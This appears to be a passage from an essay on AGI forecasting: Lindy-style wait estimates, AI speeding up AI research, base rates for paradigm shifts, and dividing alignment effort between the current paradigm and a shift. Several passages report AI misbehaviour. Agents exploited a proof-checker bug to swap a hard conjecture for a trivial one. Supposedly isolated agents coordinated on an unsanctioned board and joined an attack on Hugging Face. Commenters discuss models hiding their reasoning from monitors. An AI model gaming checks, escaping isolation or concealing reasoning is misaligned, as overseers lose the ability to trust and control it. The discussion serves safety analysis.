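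The answer to the second problem rules out one approach to the first. The possible plans form a many-sided shape, and the simplex method moves along its edges from corner to corner until it reaches the best plan. Many researchers had hoped that a better rule for choosing edges would make this method strongly polynomial. But the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, which held that a short path joins any two corners, turned out to be false. On some shapes even a perfect rule would need a very large number of steps, so the new algorithm can't be just the simplex method with a better rule.

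That rules out one simple kind of refinement. The algorithm could still be a new combination of other known methods, which don't walk along edges, or it could rest on a new principle. Neither the Fourier result nor the linear programming one is strong evidence about the abstraction barrier yet, because an algorithm's speed doesn't show what kind of idea produced it.

### How long a missing idea might take

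Scott Alexander argues in his essay *New Paradigms Won't Save You* that even if today's methods aren't enough for general AI, that would be a poor reason to assume it is far away. He estimates the wait using Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that whatever has lasted a certain time will probably last about as long again. The transformer arrived nine years before he wrote, so he expects the next advance of that size in about nine more years. He dates modern deep learning to 2010 and expects to wait sixteen years for an advance as important as that.

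The rule assumes that the present is a random moment in the gap between two advances. If the last advance came a years ago, the chance of waiting more than t years for the next one is a / (a + t). The transformer came nine years ago, so the chance of waiting more than three years is 9 / 12, or 75 percent, and the chance of a sooner advance is 25 percent. The table applies the formula to those two advances and to reasoning models, which Alexander also lists as a landmark.

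| Last comparable advance | 25% chance within | 50% chance within | 75% chance within |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modern deep learning, 2010 | 5 years | 16 years | 48 years |
| The transformer, 2017 | 3 years | 9 years | 27 years |
| Reasoning models, 2024 | 8 months | 2 years | 6 years |

Alexander emphasizes the first column, and he is right that a one-in-four chance within three to five years is high enough to take seriously. But the same formula gives a one-in-four chance that the next idea like the transformer will take more than 27 years. The result also depends heavily on which past advance the missing idea is assumed to resemble, and people disagree about that.

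He thinks the formula is more likely to overestimate the wait, because the number of AI researchers has grown so fast. He also expects AI companies to put a new idea to use quickly, since they already have the computing power.

Alexander adds that companies have little reason to look for a new paradigm while scaling still works. If it stopped working, they would try the many proposals researchers have already made, and would probably find a new paradigm quickly if one of those proposals were right. They would be betting on new combinations of known techniques, because the proposals can't include an idea that nobody has had yet.

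### AI that speeds up AI research

The strongest reason to expect a short wait is that AI now does some of the research. Genewein and colleagues discuss an earlier study of Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip. The study found that sustaining this doubling takes about 18 times as many researchers as in the 1970s, because each improvement has become harder to find. Training that many people took decades. If AI systems could do the same work, a company might run 18 times as many within hours by moving computing power from other tasks. "Effective compute", which combines growth in the amount and quality of hardware with improvements in algorithms, has recently grown about tenfold a year. At that rate, the company could run 18 times as many systems at the same cost in a little over a year.

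Some evidence suggests that the speed-up has begun. METR, which evaluates AI models, examined Anthropic's internal data for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. It estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the estimate properly.

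Alexander's nine years would become four and a half if the search for new paradigms also went twice as fast, but METR's finding doesn't show that it does. A model that writes code and runs experiments can save researchers a great deal of time on refinement without making them any more likely to think of the next transformer.

The estimate of faster research has nonetheless changed some forecasts. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* five days after METR's assessment. The update's forecasters now all think that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless people deliberately slow development. Previously, even the forecaster who expected it soonest gave only a 50 percent chance of its arriving before 2029. They also give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually every task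 before 2028. Their main evidence is an estimate that AI is already speeding up research at one company, so their forecast is probably not independent support for METR's conclusion.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel reached a similar view, partly because of progress in mathematics. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), published a week before the Riemann proof, Patel expects AI to match the best AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. Earlier that year, Patel would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away.

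Yudkowsky makes the connection more strongly, arguing in remarks Mowshowitz quotes that the methods behind the Riemann proof should make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test", including improving AI.

Parts of AI research fit that description well. Researchers can measure whether a program runs faster or whether a new design for a small model reduces its errors. But no single test measures general intelligence, and Genewein and colleagues warn that AI systems under strong pressure to score well may exploit mistakes in the tests. They describe an experiment in which a group of AI agents had to prove increasingly difficult conjectures. One agent found a bug in the automated proof checker that let it replace a hard problem with a trivial one, and the trick spread quickly through the group. Some agents objected and tried to alert the organizers, but they had no way to stop the others.

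Mathematicians have spent decades making proof checkers reliable, and the Riemann proof passed several of them. AI researchers have no equally reliable test for a new architecture. Results from small models can be misleading, and training a large model takes time and money even if an AI system proposed the architecture.

### Reasons to expect a longer wait

The AI researcher François Chollet said in a 2024 interview with Patel that OpenAI "set back progress to AGI by five to 10 years" (quoted in Afifi-Sabet, 2026, *Quote of the day by ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet*). He argued that OpenAI's success led the leading companies to stop publishing their best research, and that language models drew money and attention away from other approaches.

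If Chollet is right, Alexander's stock of ready-made proposals may be smaller than it looks. Researchers could invent the transformer partly because other groups had published its parts, and a company can't combine techniques that its competitors keep secret. But Chollet made the remark before OpenAI released its first reasoning model and before nearly all of the mathematical results. Those results show that systems built around language models can do much more than many of their critics expected, but not whether another approach would have reached the same point sooner.

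The futurist Ramez Naam doubts that the feedback from better AI to faster AI research will sustain itself. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (September 2026), he estimated that it would have to be five to ten times stronger to do so. The estimate by Cunningham and colleagues from the same month implies that it would have to be only about 1.7 times stronger. A gap this large suggests that nobody can measure the feedback well yet.

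Naam argues that the feedback is weak because real research is harder than the tests on which AI does so well, and because each further improvement takes far more resources. He also saw no sign that progress was accelerating. METR's assessment, published about six weeks later, counts against this, at least for well-specified tasks at one company. But progress can speed up for a while without becoming self-sustaining. Naam still expects AI to improve extremely fast by the standards of other technologies, and he admits that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated it.

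General AI doesn't require a self-sustaining loop. If known methods are nearly enough, ordinary progress could supply the rest. The loop's strength matters more if several ideas are missing, because researchers might then need automated help to find them all within a few years.

The AI researcher Ege Erdil made a more cautious forecast on November 27, a week after the Riemann proof, in a debate that Patel published as *AI researchers debate what we should do next*. Erdil gives about a 20 percent chance that rapidly accelerating research will produce AI better than any human expert before 2029, and a median date of 2040 for full automation. The 2040 date isn't directly comparable with Patel's or the AI Futures Project's, because AI could outperform experts years before it takes over all their work. The 20 percent estimate is easier to compare, since the AI Futures Project gives a similar outcome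 at least a 35 percent chance, with a year less for it to happen.

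## Turning the evidence into a base rate for general AI

Erdil and the AI Futures Project base their forecasts mainly on what AI systems can do now. A forecaster can also start with an estimate of how often important technologies in the past needed something new, then adjust it for what researchers have learned about AI. The historical studies offer several such estimates.

| Kind of evidence | What it counts | Rate |
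|---|---|---|
| Patent codes | American patents since the late nineteenth century that introduced a new technology code | About 0.1% at most |
| Patent codes | American patents with a list of codes that no earlier patent had | 60% |
| Citations | Extremely highly cited patents that joined a new pair of technology categories | 22% |
| Citations | Extremely highly cited patents that drew on a scientific field new to their category | 12% |
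| Case histories | New ideas behind 20 military systems that came from science, not technology | 9% |
| Case histories | Key events behind five civilian innovations that were research for its own sake | 70% |
| Case histories | Famous technologies that needed a principle new to their purpose | At least 2 of 4 |
| Performance jumps | Trends with at least one robust jump of more than a century's progress | 32% |
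| Performance jumps | The ten largest jumps that came mainly from a new principle or component | 2 of 10 |

A forecaster could defend almost any number from 0.1 to 70 percent by choosing the right row. The rates differ mainly because they measure different things. Youn and colleagues counted every patent, however trivial, while Verhoeven and colleagues picked out the most cited ones. The 32 percent from AI Impacts is based on jumps, which can come from building something bigger, so it doesn't measure new ideas.

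Only two lists, the four famous technologies and the ten largest jumps, come close to showing how often a major advance needed a new principle. The combined sample is tiny, and nuclear weapons appear in both lists.

### Why the rate for all inventions is the wrong one

New components could be very rare among inventions in general but common among the ones that transformed an economy, just as very few people are two meters tall but many professional basketball players are.

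Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of evidence, shows how large the difference can be. Suppose that 10,000 of a million inventions, or 1 percent, introduce a new component, and that one in 10,000 of the other 990,000 becomes transformative, for a total of 99. If inventions with a new component are 10 times as likely to become transformative, 10 of them will, making up about 9 percent of the 109 transformative inventions. If they are 50 times as likely, 50 of them will, making up about 34 percent of 149.

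The one-in-10,000 figure doesn't affect the answer. If r is the share of all inventions that bring a new component, and k is how many times likelier those are to be transformative, then:

share of transformative inventions with a new component = rk / (rk + 1 − r)

The patent codes suggest that r could be closer to 0.1 percent than to 1 percent, which makes a big difference.

| Share of all inventions with a new component | If 10 times likelier to be transformative | If 50 times likelier | If 100 times likelier |
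|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9% | 34% | 50% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 5% | 9% |

Nobody has measured k for transformative technologies. The closest evidence comes from Verhoeven and colleagues, who found that about 0.3 percent of patents have all three of their forms of novelty. Such patents are 6 times as common as expected among patents at least two standard deviations above the average for citations, 15 times at five, and 28 times at ten. Only 2,968 patents reach that last threshold, and about a tenth of them have all three forms.

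The multiple keeps rising as the successes become more extreme, so a k of 50 for technologies like electricity isn't absurd. But even the 2,968 patents include far more inventions than have ever transformed an economy, and the three forms of novelty indicate new connections between fields rather than new components.

The advantage is much smaller after adjustment, but the unadjusted figures are more relevant here because a base rate depends on how common novel inventions are among successes, whether or not novelty caused them.

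The value of k also depends on what counts as transformative. *The double-edged sword of recombination* analyzes the text of nanotechnology patents and finds that those that started new topics tended to come from searching close to familiar technology, while economic value came from broader recombination as well as novelty. A forecaster who defines transformative technologies by the fields they started could therefore get a different rate from one who defines them by their economic effects.

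### One technology, twenty advances

Patents cover parts of a technology, so patent studies give a rate for individual advances. The forecaster wants a rate for whole technologies, which can be very different.

Suppose a technology depends on 20 advances, and each has a 95 percent chance of being a recombination of known techniques. If the advances are independent, the chance that all 20 are recombinations is 0.95²⁰, or about 36 percent. Nearly two-thirds of such technologies would therefore need at least one advance that was not a recombination.

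The result depends on how finely the forecaster divides the technology. If each advance has a 95 percent chance of being a recombination, the chance that all of them are is 77 percent for 5 advances and 0.6 percent for 100. The 95 percent figure should rise as the advances get smaller, because a small advance is less likely to contain a new principle, but nobody knows how much it should rise.

The advances behind a technology are also unlikely to be independent, because they usually come from the same field and period. Suppose four-fifths of technologies come from mature fields, where each advance has a 99 percent chance of being a recombination, and the rest come from young fields, where the chance is 79 percent. The average is still 95 percent, but the chance that all 20 advances behind a technology are recombinations rises from 36 to about 66 percent, because the new principles are concentrated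 in the young fields.

Dependence among advances can also lower the rate for whole technologies. In Arthur's theory, a radically new technology has one new base principle, supported by known parts. If every technology had exactly one new principle among its 20 advances, 95 percent of advances would be recombinations, but no technology would consist only of recombinations. So a rate of 95 percent for single advances is compatible with any rate from 0 to 95 percent for whole technologies. Only case histories can narrow this range, because they cover whole technologies rather than single advances.

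### Can AI have a reference class?

Many people object that general AI belongs to no reference class. Steam engines and transistors couldn't do research to improve themselves, and no earlier technology could have replaced people at most kinds of thinking. If the past cases aren't comparable, using their average might be worse than having no estimate.

One response is to start with a rate for technology in general and then examine each reason to think AI is different. AI Impacts did this for sudden jumps in progress. It started from a very low rate of large jumps, then reviewed arguments for a higher rate in AI, such as the argument that humans are vastly more successful than other hominids despite the little evolutionary time separating them. It found none of the arguments convincing but considered the question open. AI's own record also gave little reason to raise the rate. A later AI Impacts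 study of 38 trends found that AlexNet was not a jump of more than ten years' progress in image recognition, and that chess programs made no such jump between 1984 and 2018.

Another response is to combine several imperfect reference classes. The most thorough example is Tom Davidson's *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (2021), a report for the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy. (A prior is an estimate made before considering more specific evidence.) Davidson estimated when general AI would arrive, but forecasters can use the same method to estimate how it will arrive.

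Davidson begins with a rule from Pierre-Simon Laplace. If something has failed n times and never succeeded, the rule puts the chance of success on the next attempt at 1 / (n + 2). AI research began in 1956, so by the end of 2020, 64 years had passed without general AI. The rule gives a 1 in 66 chance of general AI in 2021 and about a 20 percent chance by the end of 2036.

Davidson rejects this estimate because the rule implies that researchers had a 1 in 2 chance of building general AI in 1956, their first year of trying. He instead sets this "first-trial probability" at 1 in 300. After n failed years, the chance for the next year is then 1 / (300 + n), which was 1 in 364 for 2021. Over the 16 years to 2036, this adds up to about 4 percent.

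He chose 1 in 300 after considering four reference classes.

| Reference class | Suggested chance of success in the first year | How informative Davidson finds it |
|---|---|---|
| Ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field is trying to build | Above 1 in 3,000, with a conservative estimate of 1 in 300 and an optimistic one of 1 in 50 | Most |
| Technologies that transformed work and society | Below 1 in 130 | Somewhat |
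| Other high-impact technologies that researchers were trying to build in 2020 | Below 1 in 100 | Weakly |
| Notable mathematical conjectures | About 1 in 170 | Least |

Davidson lists 11 ambitious technologies that succeeded, after a median of 75 years, then lowers the estimated chance of success because the list leaves out failures. The other technologies that researchers were pursuing in 2020 also limit how high the estimate can be. If researchers are working on ten transformative technologies at once, giving each a high chance of success would imply that several will arrive every decade, which has never happened.

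The data are best for mathematical conjectures, which Davidson considers the least relevant class. He calls all four arguments fairly weak and says other people could reasonably choose numbers at least three times higher or lower. But he thinks several weak arguments together can rule out extreme answers, and he finds it hard to justify a first-trial probability above 1 in 50 or below 1 in 3,000.

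Davidson also counted attempts by research or computing power instead of by years. This raised his central estimate for 2036 from 4 percent to 8 percent using research and 15 percent using computing power. Both were growing so fast that he expected the years to 2036 to contain many more attempts than the same number of earlier years. After weighing the different versions and allowing some chance that general AI is impossible, he estimated about an 8 percent chance of general AI by 2036 and 20 percent by 2100. He considered anything from 1 to 18 percent plausible for 2036.

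He tested whether his estimates change if general AI requires several separate achievements, like the technology with 20 advances. Requiring all of them made success much less likely in the first few decades of research but hardly changed the estimate for 2036, because the model doesn't assume that researchers had completed any particular number of them by 2020.

In a comment on *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"*, a guide to the method, a reader called the approach useless, objecting that AI research has no clear-cut "first trial", let alone one with a sensible probability. Davidson answers that the trials are only a convenient way to describe uncertainty about how much work general AI will take, and that the choice of numbers affects the result much more than the choice of model. This is a good defense of the mathematics, but the numbers still come from reference classes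 that may not fit.

### What happened to Davidson's estimates

Davidson imagines someone who went into isolation in 1956. Each year, this person learns only how much work and computing power went into AI research, and that general AI has not arrived.

By the end of 2026, the isolated person would have become more pessimistic. After six more years without general AI, the chance of its arriving by 2036 would have fallen from 4.2 percent to 2.6 percent in the version that counts years. The version that counts computing power would include even more failures. According to Genewein and colleagues, the computing power used in the largest training runs has grown about fourfold a year. That is about twelve doublings in six years, none of which produced general AI.

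People who could see what AI systems were doing revised their estimates sharply in the other direction. In 2026, according to Genewein and colleagues, AI systems helped translate a 500,000-line program into another programming language in under two weeks, found and drafted patches for nearly a thousand security flaws in the Linux operating system, and constructed a proof about the equations of fluid flow. The isolated person would have heard about none of this, because none of it was general AI. By November, even Erdil's relatively cautious forecast put the chance of AI better than any human expert before 2029 at 20 percent.

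Mathematics shows how a reference class can stop applying. Davidson's figure implied that a notable conjecture had about a 1 in 170 chance of being solved in any given year. The Riemann hypothesis went unsolved for 167 years, which fits that rate. AI systems then solved it and two major open problems in optimization within five days. The old rate described human mathematicians working without such systems, so it would have badly underestimated progress at the end of 2026.

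Davidson offered the 8 percent as a starting point to adjust with other evidence, so these events don't show that he made a mistake. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) gives much the same reason for using the method. Forecasts based on the details of AI may share the same errors, and a history of other technologies provides a separate check, although it usually gives later dates.

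Even a weak starting estimate is useful because it shows how strong the other evidence must be to justify a forecast. Someone who starts at 8 percent and ends at 50 percent is claiming that the evidence is about 12 times as likely if general AI will arrive by 2036 as if it won't. The results in mathematics and programming could plausibly be that strong. Someone who ends at 90 percent is claiming that the evidence is more than 100 times as likely. That may also be right, but the forecaster has to defend that specific claim, and others can ask which evidence supports it.

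### Three ways general AI could arrive

The same method can help estimate how general AI will arrive, if it does. Developers might build it through scaling alone, an evolution of the current paradigm, or a paradigm shift that replaces today's basic design or training method.

The historical studies are most useful for estimating the chance of an evolution, because adding a memory system to a language model is much like the refinements and new combinations common in patent records. They provide little evidence about scaling alone, since building another copy of the same machine doesn't earn a patent. No study has produced starting ranges for the three outcomes, so the ones below are only illustrative.

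| Outcome | Starting range | Main reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Scaling alone | 5–25% | Greater scale caused most of the largest performance jumps, but new systems usually needed new ideas as well |
| Evolution of the current paradigm | 40–75% | Refinements and new combinations account for nearly all patents and most of the work behind many major technologies |
| Paradigm shift | 10–50% | The Bayes examples give 9 and 34 percent for new components, and at least two of four famous technologies needed a new principle |

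The range for scaling is low partly because even the improved howitzer, one of the simplest cases in Project Hindsight, needed at least five new ideas. Most of the eight performance jumps that came mainly from scale broke records for things people could already do, like building a large ship or sending a message across the Atlantic. General AI would have to do some things that today's models can't do reliably at any size.

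The range for a paradigm shift is wide because a shift can happen without a new principle, and vice versa. The transformer was a paradigm shift for language models because it replaced their basic design, but it mostly combined known techniques. A future shift could do the same. Developers could also discover a new principle for storing memories and add it to a transformer, which would be an evolution rather than a paradigm shift. The rarity of new components is therefore weaker evidence against a paradigm shift than it looks.

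### Adjusting for what AI has done

Suppose a forecaster starts with 10 percent for scaling alone, 55 percent for an evolution and 35 percent for a paradigm shift. AI's results in mathematics should lower the chance of a shift, because systems built on the current design solved problems that many experts thought were decades away. Suppose these results were twice as likely if the current paradigm can lead to general AI as if it can't. A larger factor would be hard to justify from mathematics alone, because computers can check proofs, and most jobs have no equivalent check.

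Today's models still lack some abilities, such as learning after release, even though developers have made them enormously larger. This is evidence that scaling alone will not produce general AI. Suppose these gaps are twice as likely if general AI needs more than scaling.

To apply both adjustments, the forecaster multiplies each starting probability by the relevant factors, then rescales the results to add up to 100 percent.

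| Outcome | Starting estimate | After the results in mathematics | After the missing abilities as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scaling alone | 10% | 12% | 6% |
| Evolution of the current paradigm | 55% | 67% | 71% |
| Paradigm shift | 35% | 21% | 23% |

By this estimate, an evolution is much more likely than the alternatives, but the chance of a paradigm shift depends heavily on the judgment about mathematics. If the mathematical results were five times as likely under the current paradigm, instead of twice, the chance of a shift would fall to 10 percent. If they were no evidence either way, it would rise to 37 percent. The starting estimate matters about as much. A forecaster who began with 50 percent for a shift, 40 percent for an evolution and 10 percent for scaling would end with 36 percent for a shift after the same two adjustments.

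Applying a separate factor for each famous problem AI has solved would be a mistake. The proofs of autumn 2026 came from similar systems within a few weeks of each other, so forecasters learned much less from the second and third than from the first. Applying a factor of two for each of five proofs would treat what is mostly one piece of evidence as five, and would reduce the chance of a paradigm shift to about 2 percent.

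Gundlach and colleagues traced most of the gain in AI training efficiency to the switch from LSTMs to transformers. If progress in AI depends on rare changes of that kind, a forecaster should give less weight to the ordinary patent record and start nearer the top of the range for a paradigm shift.

The estimates also depend on how long general AI takes, because developers might replace the current design even if it could eventually produce general AI. Scott Alexander's rule of thumb gives even odds of another advance like the transformer within nine years. If the current paradigm needed that long to produce general AI, somebody might well find a better design first, and general AI would then come from a paradigm shift. Forecasters who expect general AI later should therefore usually give a shift a higher probability, unless they expect the search for new designs to stall.

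The definition of general AI can also change the answer. If "general" means matching the best scientists rather than most people, the abstraction barrier matters more, and a forecaster should give a paradigm shift a higher probability, because getting past the barrier might require a different kind of system.

Forecasters also have to agree on what counts as the current paradigm, which keeps changing. Genewein and colleagues count a move to pretraining by reinforcement learning as a possible paradigm shift. Reinforcement learning already takes up a growing share of training. If that share keeps growing until pretraining on human data is a minor first step, two forecasters who agree on every fact about how the system works could still disagree about whether it is a paradigm shift or an evolution of the current paradigm.

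## How to divide alignment research between the two cases

Alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems do what people intend, have to choose what to work on before forecasters agree on what counts as a paradigm shift. A researcher who spends this year studying the inside of a transformer can't also spend it on a theory that would apply to any AI. The field therefore has to divide its people between the case where general AI comes from the current paradigm, through scaling or evolution, and the case where it comes from a paradigm shift.

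### Christiano's argument for prosaic AGI

Paul Christiano argued in 2016, before the transformer existed, that prosaic AGI should probably be the largest focus of alignment research. He thought prosaic AGI was plausible, with a chance above 10 percent. He also guessed that someone in 1990, if forced to describe how general AI might work, could easily have given the same group of methods a 10 to 20 percent chance.

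Christiano also thought that nobody would know how to align such a system. Developers would probably train it by reinforcement learning, which works best with a reward that a computer can easily calculate. Profit is easy to calculate, so he imagined an automated company that learns to maximize it. A powerful enough version might sell better products, but it might also manipulate governments or extort people. A reward that captures what people want is much harder to write. Developers could agree to restrict these systems, but anyone who broke the agreement would gain an economic advantage.

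Finally, Christiano argued that researchers could start immediately. A common objection was that they should wait to see what general AI looks like. He replied that if it might come from known methods, they may already know roughly what it will look like, and that waiting for the details would help less than people think.

Suppose general AI will use one of several designs, each of which needs a completely different alignment method, and the most likely design has a 40 percent chance. If researchers work only on the method for that design now, their work has a 40 percent chance of being useful. Knowing the right design in advance would raise this to 100 percent, a 2.5-fold gain. In general, the gain is at most 1 divided by the probability of the most likely design. A 2.5-fold gain isn't worth waiting for if the wait leaves researchers only a year or two to work.

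This calculation works only if the right design is on the list. If general AI comes after a paradigm shift, the right design might be missing, and even the most likely design that anyone can name today could have a very small chance of being right. Christiano answered that any general AI would probably share many techniques with a prosaic one, so some of the alignment work on prosaic AI would still apply.

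### MIRI's doubts

The main opposition came from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded. According to Christiano, some researchers there thought that people would need a much deeper understanding of intelligence before they could build an aligned AI, and that everyone would be in serious trouble if developers built general AI without it.

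Yudkowsky often supports this view by comparing AI training with evolution. Natural selection favored people who passed on their genes, but it didn't make them want to pass on as many as possible, and they invented contraception. Similarly, a developer who rewards good behavior may get a system that has other goals and behaves well only while that serves them. Better rewards wouldn't solve this, because the developer still wouldn't know what the system's goals were.

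A commenter on Thane Ruthenis's *Current AIs Provide Nearly No Data Relevant to AGI Alignment* (2023) draws the opposite lesson from evolution, arguing that humans are one of the most successful species ever by the standard of natural selection, even though culture has changed much faster than genes. Both descriptions of humans are accurate, but they support different conclusions about AI because people disagree about how closely a powerful system's goals would have to match ours.

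Second-hand accounts of MIRI's position need some caution. In the forum thread *Thoughts on the Feasibility of Prosaic AGI Alignment?*, a more optimistic participant admitted to answering a "stereotyped caricature" of MIRI because people at MIRI said little about their views.

Christiano replied that proving a problem unsolvable is very hard, because the proof has to rule out every possible solution. He thought MIRI's arguments were nowhere near that standard. He added that even if MIRI was right, working on the problem could show why it was unsolvable, which would be extremely important to know. In that case, developers couldn't expect to catch up on alignment after building general AI, so people would have to coordinate to prevent a catastrophe.

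MIRI has since moved toward persuading people to coordinate. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) reports that MIRI's technical research group closed in 2024 and lists the organization under advocacy from that year on.

### Whether today's systems are the right ones to study

Ruthenis objects that alignment researchers may be studying the wrong thing. MIRI worries about agents that can model the world, make plans and hide them, as people can. Ruthenis thinks the systems produced by today's training methods may have little in common with such agents, even though both are called AI. Studying today's systems to understand those agents could then be like studying the hand-written opponents in a video game from 2000 to learn how a language model works.

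Ruthenis accepted the evidence that the language models of 2023 weren't secretly plotting. He took it as a sign that language models wouldn't become general AI, whereas optimists took it as a sign that general AI would be safe. In his view, the same missing ability made the models both safe and limited. Developers could make them 1,000 times larger without risking a catastrophe, but the models would never make "stellar scientific discoveries" on their own.

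Ruthenis worries most about the moment someone removes the limit. He imagines a researcher who correctly concludes that current models are safe, then finds a small design change that makes them more capable. The researcher still thinks of the new system as a language model with a minor improvement and doesn't notice that the old evidence of safety no longer applies.

Ruthenis's prediction about discoveries has fared badly. Claude helped prove the Riemann hypothesis, and OpenAI's systems solved two major problems in optimization. Ruthenis could reply that he didn't mean systems like these, since he allowed that language models with extra software and slight design changes might escape the limit. Extensive reinforcement learning might count as such a change. If so, developers passed the limit by extending the current paradigm, and research on that paradigm is more relevant than he thought.

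Current systems have also started to provide direct evidence of dangerous behavior. Stan (2026) reports in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to use untrustworthy AI safely, investigated a 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, which also investigated, reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. The incident seems relevant to general AI, though it doesn't show that general AI would behave the same way.

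Commenters on Ruthenis's essay had already challenged him. One wrote that researchers could learn a lot from current models through careful experiments, such as training a model to misbehave and then testing ways to catch it. Ruthenis conceded that "nearly no data" might not have been the most accurate title, but he stood by the narrower claim that the limits of current models may not apply to general AI.

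The same commenter argued that an AI might be able to do research but unable to make complicated plans without writing them down. People could then catch a dangerous plan by reading the AI's reasoning. The commenter gave this combination about a 15 percent chance, and another commenter thought it was much more likely. A third warned that training could reward models for concealing their thoughts, and that developers were already working on designs that pass along hidden numbers instead of words. Such a design, adopted for efficiency, could end one of the most useful ways of monitoring AI, much as Ruthenis feared.

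### A simple model of the best split

A simple model can show how much these disagreements matter. It assumes that each doubling of effort on a problem brings the same benefit, so the hundredth researcher adds much less than the tenth.

*Allocating risk mitigation across time* (Cotton-Barratt, 2015) gives a reason to expect this when nobody knows how hard a problem is. Suppose a solution could take anywhere from 10 to 10,000 years of one person's work, and is equally likely to arrive during any doubling in that range. Going from 100 to 200 years of work then adds about 10 percentage points to the chance of success. Going from 1,000 to 2,000 adds the same amount but takes ten times as much additional work.

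Let p₁ be the chance that general AI comes from the current paradigm and v₁ the value of work done on that case now. Let p₂ and v₂ be the same for a paradigm shift. If x₁ and x₂ are the shares of effort, the field should maximize:

p₁v₁ ln(x₁) + p₂v₂ ln(x₂)

At the best split, moving one researcher from either case to the other wouldn't help. An extra researcher adds p₁v₁/x₁ in one case and p₂v₂/x₂ in the other, and these are equal when:

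x₁ = p₁v₁ / (p₁v₁ + p₂v₂)

Each case should therefore get a share of effort proportional to its probability times the value of working on it now. That value is probably lower for a paradigm shift, because researchers don't know what the new design will be. The table shows how the split changes.

| Chance of current paradigm and of shift | Value of work now | Best split of effort |
|---|---|---|
| 60% and 40% | 1 and 0.5 | 75% and 25% |
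| 80% and 20% | 1 and 0.5 | 89% and 11% |
| 60% and 40% | 1 and 1 | 60% and 40% |
| 60% and 40% | 1 and 0.1 | 94% and 6% |

If work on a shift is half as valuable as work on the current paradigm, the earlier illustrative estimate of a 23 percent chance of a shift would put 87 percent of the effort into the current paradigm and 13 percent into a shift. Someone who thinks work on an unknown design is nearly worthless should give it only a few percent, even if a shift is quite likely. On MIRI's view, work on the current paradigm is less valuable, so a larger share would go to preparing for a shift.

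The split also depends on how quickly returns diminish. In the first example, if the field had to quadruple its effort to double the benefit, the best split would be 90 to 10 instead of 75 to 25. If each doubling of effort halved the remaining danger, it would be 63 to 37. Nobody has measured which of these assumptions best fits alignment research, so the exact percentages mean little. But under all of them, the less likely case gets some of the effort.

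### Work that helps in both cases

Some research is useful in both cases, and it can be worth adding even if specialized work is more useful in each one. Suppose a general method is 70 percent as useful as specialized work if the current paradigm continues, and 50 percent as useful after a shift. These figures add up to 120 percent. When the field is at the best split between the two kinds of specialized work, any method whose figures add up to more than 100 percent is a better use of the next researcher than either kind.

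With 100 researchers and the same 60 and 40 percent chances, the best plan is to put 83 on the general method, 17 on the current paradigm and none specifically on a shift. The current paradigm would still get the equivalent of 75 specialists (17 + 0.7 × 83), and a shift would get about 42 instead of 25. If the general method were only 50 percent as useful in one case and 30 percent in the other, the two figures would add up to 80 percent, and nobody should work on it unless the field was badly out of balance.

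Where a new researcher should go depends on where everyone else already works, as well as on the best overall split. Suppose 950 people work on the current paradigm and 50 on a shift, but the best split is 75 to 25. The next researcher would add about six times as much by working on a shift, even if they think a shift is the less likely case. If work on a shift is still assumed to be half as valuable, they would have to be more than 90 percent confident in the current paradigm to prefer joining the 950.

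Talent can change which case a researcher should work on. A gifted programmer who would make a poor mathematician might easily do six times as much good working on current systems as on mathematical theory.

### Which research would survive a paradigm shift

The hardest part of the model to estimate is how much existing research would carry over. The table gives a rough judgment for five main lines of research, based on what each needs from an AI system.

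| Research line | What it needs | Likely usefulness after a shift |
|---|---|---|
| Theory of agents | A system that has goals and makes choices | High, if the theory works at all |
| Evaluations | Behavior that people can test | High for the methods, low for particular tests |
| Oversight of stronger systems | Arguments or work that people can check | Fairly high, except for reading a model's reasoning |
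| Training methods for language models | A system that learns from feedback, and often one that understands human language | Mixed |
| Interpretability | Internal numbers that researchers can read and change | Moderate for a new neural network, low for anything else |

**Interpretability** researchers examine the numbers inside a model to try to work out how it reaches its answers. Their methods have carried over from one design to another before. Around 2020, Chris Olah and colleagues traced how image recognition networks detect curves and other shapes, and some of these researchers soon adapted the approach to transformers. They needed new methods for attention, which the image networks didn't have. Researchers have also picked out individual concepts inside language models using sparse coding, a technique borrowed from neuroscientists who used it in the 1990s to model vision.

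Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) lists similar studies of image generators, the game-playing program AlphaZero and a recurrent network that solves puzzles. All of these systems are neural networks, so the studies provide little evidence about a more radical change. The review also describes a small group of theorists who think today's tools for reading and steering models wouldn't work on very different hardware, such as chips that imitate the brain. Even between similar models, the tools transfer better than the findings, because researchers have to map each new model's concepts again.

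The best example of transfer is a training method. In 2017 Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind showed people pairs of short video clips and asked which clip was better. They trained one network to predict these choices and used its predictions as the reward for training another. A simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 comparisons, although nobody had written a formula for one. OpenAI later used the same method to train language models to follow instructions, and it became central to training ChatGPT.

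Research on simulated robots in 2017 therefore contributed greatly to aligning a kind of system that barely existed at the time. But some newer methods depend on more specific features of language models. Developers now write long descriptions of how a model should behave and train it to follow them, which works only if the model already understands the words. According to Arb Research, people who align models by repeatedly adjusting their outputs often assume that the models learn roughly human concepts. A system that learned mainly from its own experience might not learn such concepts.

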